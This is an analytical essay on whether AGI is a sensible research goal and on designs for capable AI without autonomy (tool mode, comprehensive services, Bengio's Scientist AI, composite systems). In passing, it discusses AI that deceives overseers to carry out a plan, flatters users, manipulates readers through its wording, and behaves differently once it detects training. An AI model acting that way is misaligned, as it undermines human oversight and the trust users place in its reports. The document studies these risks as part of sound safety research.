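Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a point at which AGI arrives. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war immediately. They expect AGI to have no observable moment of arrival, because no particular level of capability has special significance. They also expect its economic effects to take time, because companies must first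 build products, workers must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. This took decades with electricity and computing.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI has so many definitions because people care about its expected effects but have to define it by a system's properties. Those effects depend heavily on the environment in which people use the system. A company's declaration of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act.

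When OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced the AGI era in September, the label changed little, as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted. No legal requirement followed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review Brockman cited was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release. OpenAI did restrict Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, but it did so because the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. That specific capability required action at once, before any slow spread through the economy.

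Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from slow diffusion also applies better to work that depends on slow experiments than to work a computer can check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent technical checks within a week. Mathematicians did not have to wait decades for that result. Inc. Russia adds, however, that researchers now have more and more results to check and interpret, and that AI cannot shorten many of the experiments that physics, chemistry and biology need.

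### Six traps in the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned with what the goal does to research on the way. They describe six traps, all of which exist elsewhere in AI but which they think AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of Consensus: a shared word makes people appear to agree on a goal when they don't.
- Supercharging Bad Science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute. Researchers may present an engineering success as a tested hypothesis, or an exploratory finding as confirmation.
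- Presuming Value-Neutrality: the choice of which abilities count as intelligence is partly political and ethical, and researchers conceal this when they treat it as purely technical.
- Goal Lottery: money, circumstances or luck can establish a goal that has little merit of its own. Their examples are OpenAI's stress on economic value and the pursuit of top benchmark scores.
- Generality Debt: developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, and the delay makes that work harder. "Generality" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning.
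- Normalized Exclusion: the communities that AI affects, experts from other disciplines and researchers without vast computing power have little influence over the goal.

Instead, they want researchers to state specific scientific, engineering and social goals, to pursue many of them by different methods, and to involve more people in choosing them. They admit that better definitions could avoid some traps, and credit Morris and colleagues with exposing the disagreements behind the term AGI. But a single goal would still conflict with having many goals, and they expect "intelligence" and "generality" to encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field insists on one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is at least as vague as AGI, though it directs attention to the people a system should serve.

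The best reply is that pursuing a single ambitious goal has worked. Goertzel told Musser that people who talked of building thinking machines seemed crazy in the 1990s, when funding and confidence were low, and that he and others thought the field needed to dream big again. General-purpose models have since justified much of that ambition. In autumn 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig used Astra to propose a solution to a problem more than 50 years old, how to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice of points in space and time. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used the same model, with no need for a separate AI, to develop a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity.

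These examples are good evidence for generality but weaker evidence for AGI as a goal. Physicists worked with the models, whose value did not depend on matching people at everything else. AlphaFold came from a company that wants to build AGI, but it achieved a specific scientific goal of the kind Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, so a laboratory can apparently pursue both.

Events in 2026 confirm some of the traps more than others. The disagreement over AGI is as wide as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues described, but hardly anyone could now mistake it for consensus. When Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Huang had not defined it. Hindustan Times reports that days before Astra's launch, Sam Altman had called AGI, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 support the worry about loose scientific claims,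 although the foundation behind the test disclosed the difference between them. The same objection does not apply to a computer-checked proof.

Astra's skill at hacking is a good example of Generality Debt. OpenAI built a model for a very wide range of uses, then had to decide who could safely use all of its abilities. The charge of a Goal Lottery looks weaker than it did in 2025, since general-purpose models have now shown considerable engineering merit. But technical success doesn't determine whether the goal is neutral or who should choose it, since a model can prove theorems while serving aims that a few companies set.

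Some forecasters already use more specific terms. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi discusses when AI will be able to automate all AI research and when it will be able to do every digital task. These milestones are clearer than AGI and no less ambitious, so researchers could follow the advice to be specific and still build highly general, autonomous systems.

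## Designs for capable AI without general autonomy

To build a powerful system that is not AGI, an engineer has to limit it somewhere in the design. Karnofsky would leave out the step in which the program acts. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would spread general ability over many services that each do a bounded job. Bengio would train a system to estimate what is true without giving it goals that depend on the answer. Aguirre would combine limited parts under guarantees of human control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI would confine very capable systems to particular domains. None of these designs depends on keeping AI weak, and each could fail in a different way.

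### Tool mode

In an argument reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Holden Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that share a first step. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which uses a destination and traffic data to score several routes. A driver who dislikes the top route can change the settings and try again. A programmer could turn an agent into a tool by replacing one instruction, as long as the calculation is a separate step. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

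Earlier writers had considered an "oracle AI" that only answers questions, but they usually pictured an agent locked in a box, or one whose goal was to be helpful. Karnofsky's tool has neither a boxed agent's goals nor the goal of being helpful. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

Karnofsky gave similar answers to people who thought a powerful tool would turn into an agent. If the program needed more data, it could display a proposal to collect them. People could stop reviewing such proposals one domain at a time, as experience showed that review was unnecessary. A tool could also help improve its own code over a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool. These answers assume that programmers can separate scoring actions from executing them. He found this assumption intuitive but was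 not highly confident in it.

Karnofsky had also sketched his tool as a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the winner. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, counted four components that the sketch names without explaining:

- an understanding of what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to
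- a way to find good plans without checking every possible one
- an explanation that the user can follow

An agent would need the first three as well, so he expected the tool to require much the same safety research. Finding good plans was harder than the sketch implied. Computer scientists needed about 30 years, new mathematics and new code to produce a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that planned better than people would have to do similar original research, which is very different from comparing routes.

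Yudkowsky's best objection is that users may be unable to check a tool's explanation of its recommendations. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no biologist could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted. A short summary of either calculation has to leave out almost everything, and the user cannot tell whether the omitted part mattered.

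The obvious remedy, making the program prefer plans that people can understand, would lead it to choose its words by their predicted effect on the reader, and so to act on the world through that reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The report was accurate, and the death eliminated the disease at no cost. Scoring the program on good outcomes instead of accuracy would not be safe either, since a useful falsehood might then score higher than the truth.

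A programmer could try to separate the choice of plan from the choice of words. This is difficult because, as one commenter on Karnofsky's text noted, the prediction step is ambiguous. The program might predict what follows if people carry out an action, or what follows if it displays that action on the screen. Only the second prediction includes the effect of the display, so a program restricted to the first would have no basis for exploiting that effect, but it also could not warn anyone that people might misread its advice.

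Language models have since supplied usable versions of all four components, and nobody had to write down a formula for what users want. Karnofsky was right that very capable software could spend most of its time answering questions. But a language model's fluent explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer, so the problem of the misleading summary remains. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software never asks permission. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, because the driver's advice would be more trouble than it is worth. The writer Gwern Branwen later extended this point into an argument that agents outperform tools.

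### Services that add up to general ability

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both discussing a single powerful program. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to that starting point because it assumed that a superintelligent system would have a mind like that of an idealised human decision maker. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), begins with how engineers develop AI. They choose a problem, define a space of solutions, state an objective and run an optimisation method until they have a system that does the task.

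Drexler calls such a system a service. According to the AI researcher Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service uses bounded resources and time to deliver a bounded result for some task. A superhuman translator would be a service, even though it would need extensive knowledge of history, engineering and science.

Creating a service is itself a task, so engineers could build services that create other services. A customer with a new task would submit a description, and the service-building service would train a new system or combine existing ones. Together, the services could do any task, although no single service could. Society would then have the abilities of an AGI before anyone knew how to build one as a single agent, and building such an agent would be optional. AI research could also accelerate itself, because research services would improve the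 basic components of AI and better components would improve the research services, without any program rewriting itself.

Under Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), people would make the important strategic decisions with advice from AI services, while services would handle tactical matters that needed fast reactions. Basic AI research could run without human involvement, so CAIS is compatible with an intelligence explosion. People who favor useful systems as a way to slow AI progress therefore can't rely on CAIS to do so.

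Drexler's case for safety rests on the limits of each service. A system that must finish a translation by noon gains nothing from power it could acquire in the following decade. Strong optimisation for one job also tends to remove whatever does not help with that job. Because services exchange information through defined channels, engineers can check what each one received and which other services it called, even if they cannot interpret its inner workings.

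Shah accepted much of this but doubted that a collection of services would stay competitive. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a task end to end had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected CAIS to arrive before AGI, since structured methods tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought a single agent would do better at most tasks once someone could build it.

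Wei Dai, a computer scientist who replied to Shah's summary, doubted that bounded services would be safe. He imagined someone asking a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service delivers on time and within its budget, but the plan involves deceiving anyone who might stop it, or even causes human extinction. Shah answered that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the service, which should make them easier for people to find and fix, though he admitted that he could not really say why. A person who read the plan might well reject it, but in Dai's example the developer had removed the human reader to save time. This is the most serious gap in the design, because long-term planning is one of the services customers would value most.

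Dai also asked what would stop someone from assembling an AGI out of services as soon as that became possible. Drexler expected a period in which responsible developers could use superintelligent services to prepare defences, but Dai saw no reason for such a delay. As Shah reads him, Drexler would reply that an AGI could do little that the collection of services could not already do, so there would be little advantage in rushing to build one. That reply fails if single agents perform better than collections of services.

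Shah has mostly been right in the dispute over performance. A single general-purpose model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, tasks for which developers once trained separate models. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services and had not anticipated anything like language models. He thought they had significantly weakened, but not destroyed, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and that developers would probably build such agents.

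He still believed that his abstract model fitted the facts well. Companies adapt general models to bounded roles through instructions and further training, so general ability makes specialisation easier. He knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent was more valuable, or safer, than an arrangement of task-focused ones.

This is a fair description of the market, but it changes the safety argument. A system that has learned only to translate cannot break into a bank's network, but a general-purpose model used for translation may be able to, and only its training, instructions and permissions prevent it from doing so. Drexler observed that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily play an agent with bad intentions. In his original design, a service was safe partly because of what it could not do, whereas the safety of a service built on a general model depends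 much more on what its operators allow.

### Scientist AI

If developers must rely on a system with broad knowledge, Bengio wants to change how it acquires that knowledge, so that it has no aims to restrain. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the result a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It takes in observations and a question, and returns the probability of an answer and an explanation.

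The 2025 design has two parts. The world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose the world model gives a 70 percent probability to the theory that a drug works by relaxing blood vessels and 30 percent to the theory that it works by slowing the heart. If the drug has an 80 percent chance of helping a certain patient under the first theory and a 20 percent chance under the second, the inference machine weights the two predictions by the theories' probabilities and answers 62 percent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A doctor can look at the theories separately and see that the answer is uncertain partly because nobody knows how the drug works.

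This calculation has one correct result for a given set of data and starting assumptions, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with evidence that today's models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. They want to use a Scientist AI to help researchers, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and eventually help people build superintelligence more safely.

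Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). It wants to build systems with as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. Karnofsky's tool mode mainly restricts what a program can do, while LawZero also wants to prevent goals from forming during training, including goals that no programmer intended.

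#### How the 2026 version works

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed version with three stages.

In the first stage, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. Most text becomes a record of who said what and when. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter the data as established facts. If someone threatens revenge, for example, the system treats the threat as a fact about that person and tries to explain it. An ordinary language model learns to continue such sentences, and may learn the motive as well as the wording.

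In the second stage, a predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It can answer directly or work through intermediate statements that a component called the Explainer proposes. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer might outline a proof, and the predictor would estimate whether each step holds. Whenever the data include a person's claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth as one possible reason the person made it, so that the predictor learns to judge what is true as well as what people tend to say.

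In the third stage, ordinary code that people can audit determines whether the system releases an answer. The code uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the system released the answer and if it withheld it. If the difference is above a fixed threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The main safety rule is that, during training, developers may not reward, rank or select predictors by what happens after people use their answers. They may record those events and include them in the data for a later training run, but only as observations to explain. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Developers have trained most chatbots the opposite way, by rewarding answers that people approve of, which can teach a model to flatter. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

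#### The safety bound

Training has an element of chance, so one run might still produce a dangerous predictor even if nothing in the process rewards danger. The 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

A predictor is dangerous here if using it, even with the release check in place, would raise the probability of a specified harm above a set threshold. The researchers group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones a thousand times more common, the limit would be one in a million.

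The proof doesn't give values for *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. To advance a hidden plan, a predictor would have to label a series of dangerous steps as safe and keep its answers consistent. They argue that *C* is small because training gives no signal that favours such a pattern. Someone who believes that networks trained on human text tend to pick up human scheming by accident will expect a larger *C*. The theorem cannot settle that disagreement, but experiments might, and the team has proposed some.

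The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, people who misuse correct answers, several predictors working together, or agents built on top of the predictor. It does not guarantee that the data contain enough information for the system to recognise a hazard. The first stage is only a list of requirements, with no finished method for sorting facts from claims. The predictor might also hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

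The design handles Yudkowsky's despairing patient better than tool mode did, because training never rewards a prediction for making itself come true. But if the patient's state of mind affects the outcome, a gloomy prognosis and a hopeful one might both prove accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which to give. The release code then selects one using written criteria that prioritize safety. People therefore still have to decide in advance which of several self-fulfilling predictions the system should make.

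#### What LawZero has built

LawZero published this safety case in the summer of 2026 but has not yet demonstrated a working product. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the organisation has about 40 employees and that its immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. The guardrail would estimate whether an action by an agent such as Claude or Gemini could cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components.

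LawZero's published experiments concern existing language models. Its researchers altered the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. One of the alterations resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. That would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The finding gives some support to LawZero's decision to change the training itself, but it is not evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

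Timing may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. The leading models improve quickly and matching them costs enormous sums, so a small organisation's guardrail could be too weak to judge the agents it monitors. The design may also come to include agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. If those succeed, the Scientist AI will have served as a safer foundation for agents rather than a replacement for them, though that is still a worthwhile aim.

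### Composite and domain-limited systems

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes combining AI components with ordinary software, rather than building a new kind of model, so that people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. Some components might be opaque, but none would come close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. This resembles CAIS, but Drexler relied mainly on the limits of each task, while Aguirre also demands guaranteed control.

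Under that demand, people must take a central role in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Where the system does act on its own, its builders must guarantee the limits of its action. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example one showing that a person can always shut the program down.

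When Aguirre wrote, programmers could prove such things only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he hoped that AI would extend the method. AI has since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so this part of his proposal now looks more realistic. Stating the property to be proved is harder. "The program halts when someone presses this button" is precise enough to prove, but "people make the key decisions" is not, because it depends on whether the person at the screen understands the choice and has time to refuse. By Aguirre's definition, a composite that is already general and capable lacks only autonomy to be AGI, so his design depends heavily on people making the key decisions, which is the hardest property to formalise.

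Suleyman would also limit the domain. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he announced a team at Microsoft AI that would aim for advanced AI in the service of people. He rejected an unbounded, highly autonomous system and preferred systems that address particular problems within set limits. His examples included medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone.

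"Superintelligence" has a narrower meaning here than usual. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but did nothing else would be as narrow as AlphaFold. It would take in a patient's history and test results and return a diagnosis, and the doctor and patient would decide on treatment. The companion fits the plan less well, because it would need most of the range of a general-purpose model to help someone with work, health and family troubles. It would therefore have to be limited by restrictions on its behaviour rather than by a narrow domain.

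### Planning a clinical trial

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new heart drug prevents deaths. Someone has to define the question, design the trial, get it approved, treat the patients, and decide whether to continue if the drug appears to cause harm. The designs divide this work roughly as follows.

| Step | Tool mode | Services | Scientist AI | Composite or domain-limited system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
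| Decide what the trial must show | Doctors | Doctors | Doctors | Doctors |
| Propose designs | Program | Planning service, with help from others | Doctors or a separate generator; the predictor estimates what each design would reveal | Medical model with statistical software |
| Choose a design | Doctors | Doctors | Doctors | Doctors |
| Approve the trial | Ethics committee | Ethics committee | Ethics committee | Ethics committee |
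| Schedule visits and assign doses | Staff | Services, within the approved plan | Staff | Software, within guaranteed limits |
| Look for signs of harm | Staff, who can run the program again | Monitoring service alerts staff | Staff ask for the probability of harm | Software pauses treatment at a fixed limit |
| Stop or continue | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee | Safety committee |

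In tool mode, the doctors ask for the cheapest trial that would give a clear result. The program scores thousands of designs and displays the best three, with the cost and number of patients for each. All three exclude people over 75, because older patients drop out more often and make the result less clear. But most people who will take the drug are over 75. If the display lists the age limit only among fifty other conditions, the doctors may approve a trial that provides little information about their own patients, even though nobody deceived them and the program did exactly what they asked.

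Separate AI services could plan a clinical trial together. One reviews earlier studies, another calculates how many patients are needed, a third predicts how many each hospital can recruit, and a planning service combines the results. The plan can be wrong even if each service does its own task correctly, for instance if the recruitment forecast assumes older entry conditions. Records of what each service received would help an engineer trace the mistake. Letting the planning service revise the trial while it is running would be riskier, because a service with a bounded task would then be managing a project that lasts for years.

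A Scientist AI can help choose an experiment without carrying it out. The doctors or a separate program propose several trials, and the predictor estimates the possible results of each under competing theories of how the drug works. The most informative trial is the one whose results would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, but it might also expose patients to a higher dose. The predictor can estimate the danger, but it cannot determine how much danger the knowledge justifies. It might also be wrong about a side effect that no earlier study had measured.

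A composite system could take over more of the daily work. Its builders might prove that the dosing software never issues a dose above the approved maximum and always stops when a doctor orders it to. The proof would hold even if the medical model gave terrible advice. It would not show that the approved maximum was safe for a patient with failing kidneys, so a doctor would still have to check the dose.

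## What tools can deliver in science, medicine and education

In every design for the heart-drug trial, doctors chose the trial and a safety committee decided whether to stop it. Premise 2 is that people would give up little by keeping such decisions for themselves. Aguirre defends it in Keep the Future Human, writing that if humanity forgoes superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little".

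Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Some of the most capable systems are narrow programs that outperform people at tasks such as recognising speech or making scientific predictions. A narrow program may fail in unusual cases, but developers can choose from many designs between a single-task program and a fully general one. Above all, Aguirre thinks the world already has the experts it needs and that they only lack better tools.

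This argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that narrow, specialised programs could together deliver most of what people want. The second is that human-directed systems, whether narrow or general, could do so if people choose the problems and decide what to do with the answers. A chatbot that designs proteins and proves theorems on request is not narrow, but people can still direct it. Aguirre needs only the second claim, because he would allow general systems that answer questions without acting.

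### Narrow programs and general models

People usually cite AlphaFold as evidence that narrow systems are enough. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led its development, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins (Manyika, *Introductory Notes*, 2026). In weather forecasting, an AI system called Aardvark Weather replaced the entire chain of calculations behind a conventional numerical forecast, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Neither system requires knowledge from outside its field, and people still decide which protein to study or whether to evacuate a coast.

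In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do much of the work of specialised protein software. Protein designers usually start with a job for the protein, such as blocking a signal that helps a cancer hide from the immune system. They then look for a shape that would do the job and a sequence of amino acids that would fold into that shape.

Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated shapes for small binding proteins. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed the sequences, and other specialised models helped choose the most promising candidates. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of these in the laboratory,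 and 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, including 18 for one target and only one for another.

A specialised model, RFdiffusion, had a higher success rate in its original study, although such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter their candidates and what they count as binding. OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests, with mixed results. The figures below come from Infobae and from an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

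| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required structural feature | 43.7% success | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a required overall fold | 18.9% success | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% accuracy | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole protein's structure from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

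The general models did worst on whole-structure prediction, the task that made AlphaFold famous. A score below 0.5 usually means the predicted fold is wrong. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised tools to keep their advantage on most individual tasks.

The general model's advantage was that researchers could steer it in ordinary language. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that the company's researchers could specify a single bond between two atoms or the number of coils in a protein, and could switch tasks by changing the prompt. Specialised models accept only certain inputs, and combining these models takes considerable expertise. A laboratory without that expertise might get more from a slightly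 worse general model.

General models are also improving at tasks that specialised models were built for. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in Nature, describes a test by Xinming Tu of the company Phylo in which Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data. Against this, OpenAI points to two proteins that GPT-6.2 designed for the same new shape. Their sequences differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

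Narrow programs are enough for much of protein design, and without them the main experiment could not have reached the laboratory in the same way. People directed the work closely, from the choice of targets to the laboratory tests. None of this work has produced a medicine. A protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, and researchers would still have to find out whether the protein is stable and binds only to that target.

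Mathematics gives much less support to the case for narrow systems. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension, and the next day the company had a version in Lean, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two other central problems, in every dimension.

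The developers reached this level with general-purpose models. A program that did only mathematics might have found the same proof, since the theorem doesn't require skills such as protein design, but anyone who wants to give up general-purpose models has to show that narrower training could get as far. AlphaFold doesn't show that, because predicting a structure from a sequence is a much more uniform task than finding a new argument.

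People seem to have directed the mathematics far less than the protein work. The best description of the process covers an earlier batch of results, which OpenAI published on 6 October. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company tried a single model on about 4,000 problems, mostly using a standard prompt with an instruction to solve the problem even if it was "open". Each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. If the local smoothing proof was produced in a similar way, people did little more than choose the question.

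Still, a model that reasons for hours and then returns a proof has not acted on the world, and Aguirre could accept such a model as a passive oracle. The mathematical results are therefore evidence that some of the hardest intellectual work needs generality and long unsupervised reasoning, but not that it needs a system free to pursue its own projects.

### How much people can direct

Human direction can slow research even when an AI's answers are correct, because people may take a long time to understand them. After OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September, James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had found it very difficult to learn anything from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the manuscript could advance the field after serious rewriting, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned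 nothing (so far)* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the manuscript with the Lean proof that the computer checked and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who studies the manuscript may be learning a different argument from the one the computer verified.

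OpenAI has tried to involve human experts more. For its October results in computer science, it recruited a group to explain the models' output, including the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis that the models refuted. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company published the mathematics for anyone to interpret and left the release of the physics to a separate group. The refuted hypothesis was a widely used assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain difficult problems. Better algorithms might now be possible, but somebody has to find them. An AI could do that too, and people who care only about the algorithm would not need to understand the original proof first.

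Scientists also use AI for more ordinary work. OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that more than half of the average user's messages concerned reading and writing. More than two-thirds of the scientists used it to find or refine ideas, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. In a separate survey, 251 scientists estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast.

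Doubling the speed of some tasks is useful but not transformative. If those tasks take up half of a scientist's week, the week's work would take three-quarters as long, a speed-up of about a third. Dario Amodei has imagined a tenfold speed-up, with AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade, an idea that the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses in *Full speed ahead!*. However, hours saved are a poor measure of the best tools, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures that nobody would have had time to work out in a laboratory.

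If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, untested hypotheses will pile up. Whether this backlog favors autonomy over human direction depends on its cause. An autonomous system could do work that tools leave undone if scientists lack the time to design and interpret tests, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Both kinds of delay are probably common. The physical delays are especially long in medicine, where doctors may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths.

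UA.News reports that about 45 percent of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, warned that scientists who ask AI for ideas may crowd into popular topics. If many did, research could speed up but cover fewer topics.

People may also still be better at some of the thinking. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested how well AI agents could propose mechanisms to explain scientific observations. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below the reference hypotheses on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Giving agents access to scientific guidance often made them faster but did not consistently improve their hypotheses. These results are a reason to keep scientists involved for now, but not a lasting argument for human direction,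 since GPT-6 has already replaced GPT-5.6 Sol.

Education probably needs little autonomy from AI. A tutoring program can explain a step, set an exercise and mark the answer while a teacher decides what the class should learn and when to use the program. How much pupils benefit depends on how they use it. However capable the program is, a pupil may learn more by asking it for hints or less by copying its answers. A more autonomous tutor might call parents or remind pupils to study, but a teacher can do that too, and pupils can ignore a tutor or a teacher.

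Aguirre's confidence in human-directed tools is reasonable for education, though the benefits are far from automatic. His case is weaker in medicine, where some people want much more than improvements to what doctors can do now.

### The cost of waiting

Aguirre would accept slower cures and wait for any benefit that only AGI can bring. He expects that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", though people who die before the benefits arrive will not.

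About 170,000 people die every day. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped to establish the study of existential risk, puts those deaths at the centre of his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He makes no sharp distinction between AGI and superintelligence here, and he assumes that if the launch goes well, the AI will develop medicine that stops people from ageing.

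His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Someone alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If AGI added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AGI could add to what tools would achieve.

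Aguirre does not propose never to build AGI, so Bostrom's model of when to launch is a better test of the disagreement. Here safety research gradually reduces the risk, while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives no delay for an initial risk of 5 percent, eight months for 20 percent and 9.4 years for 50 percent.

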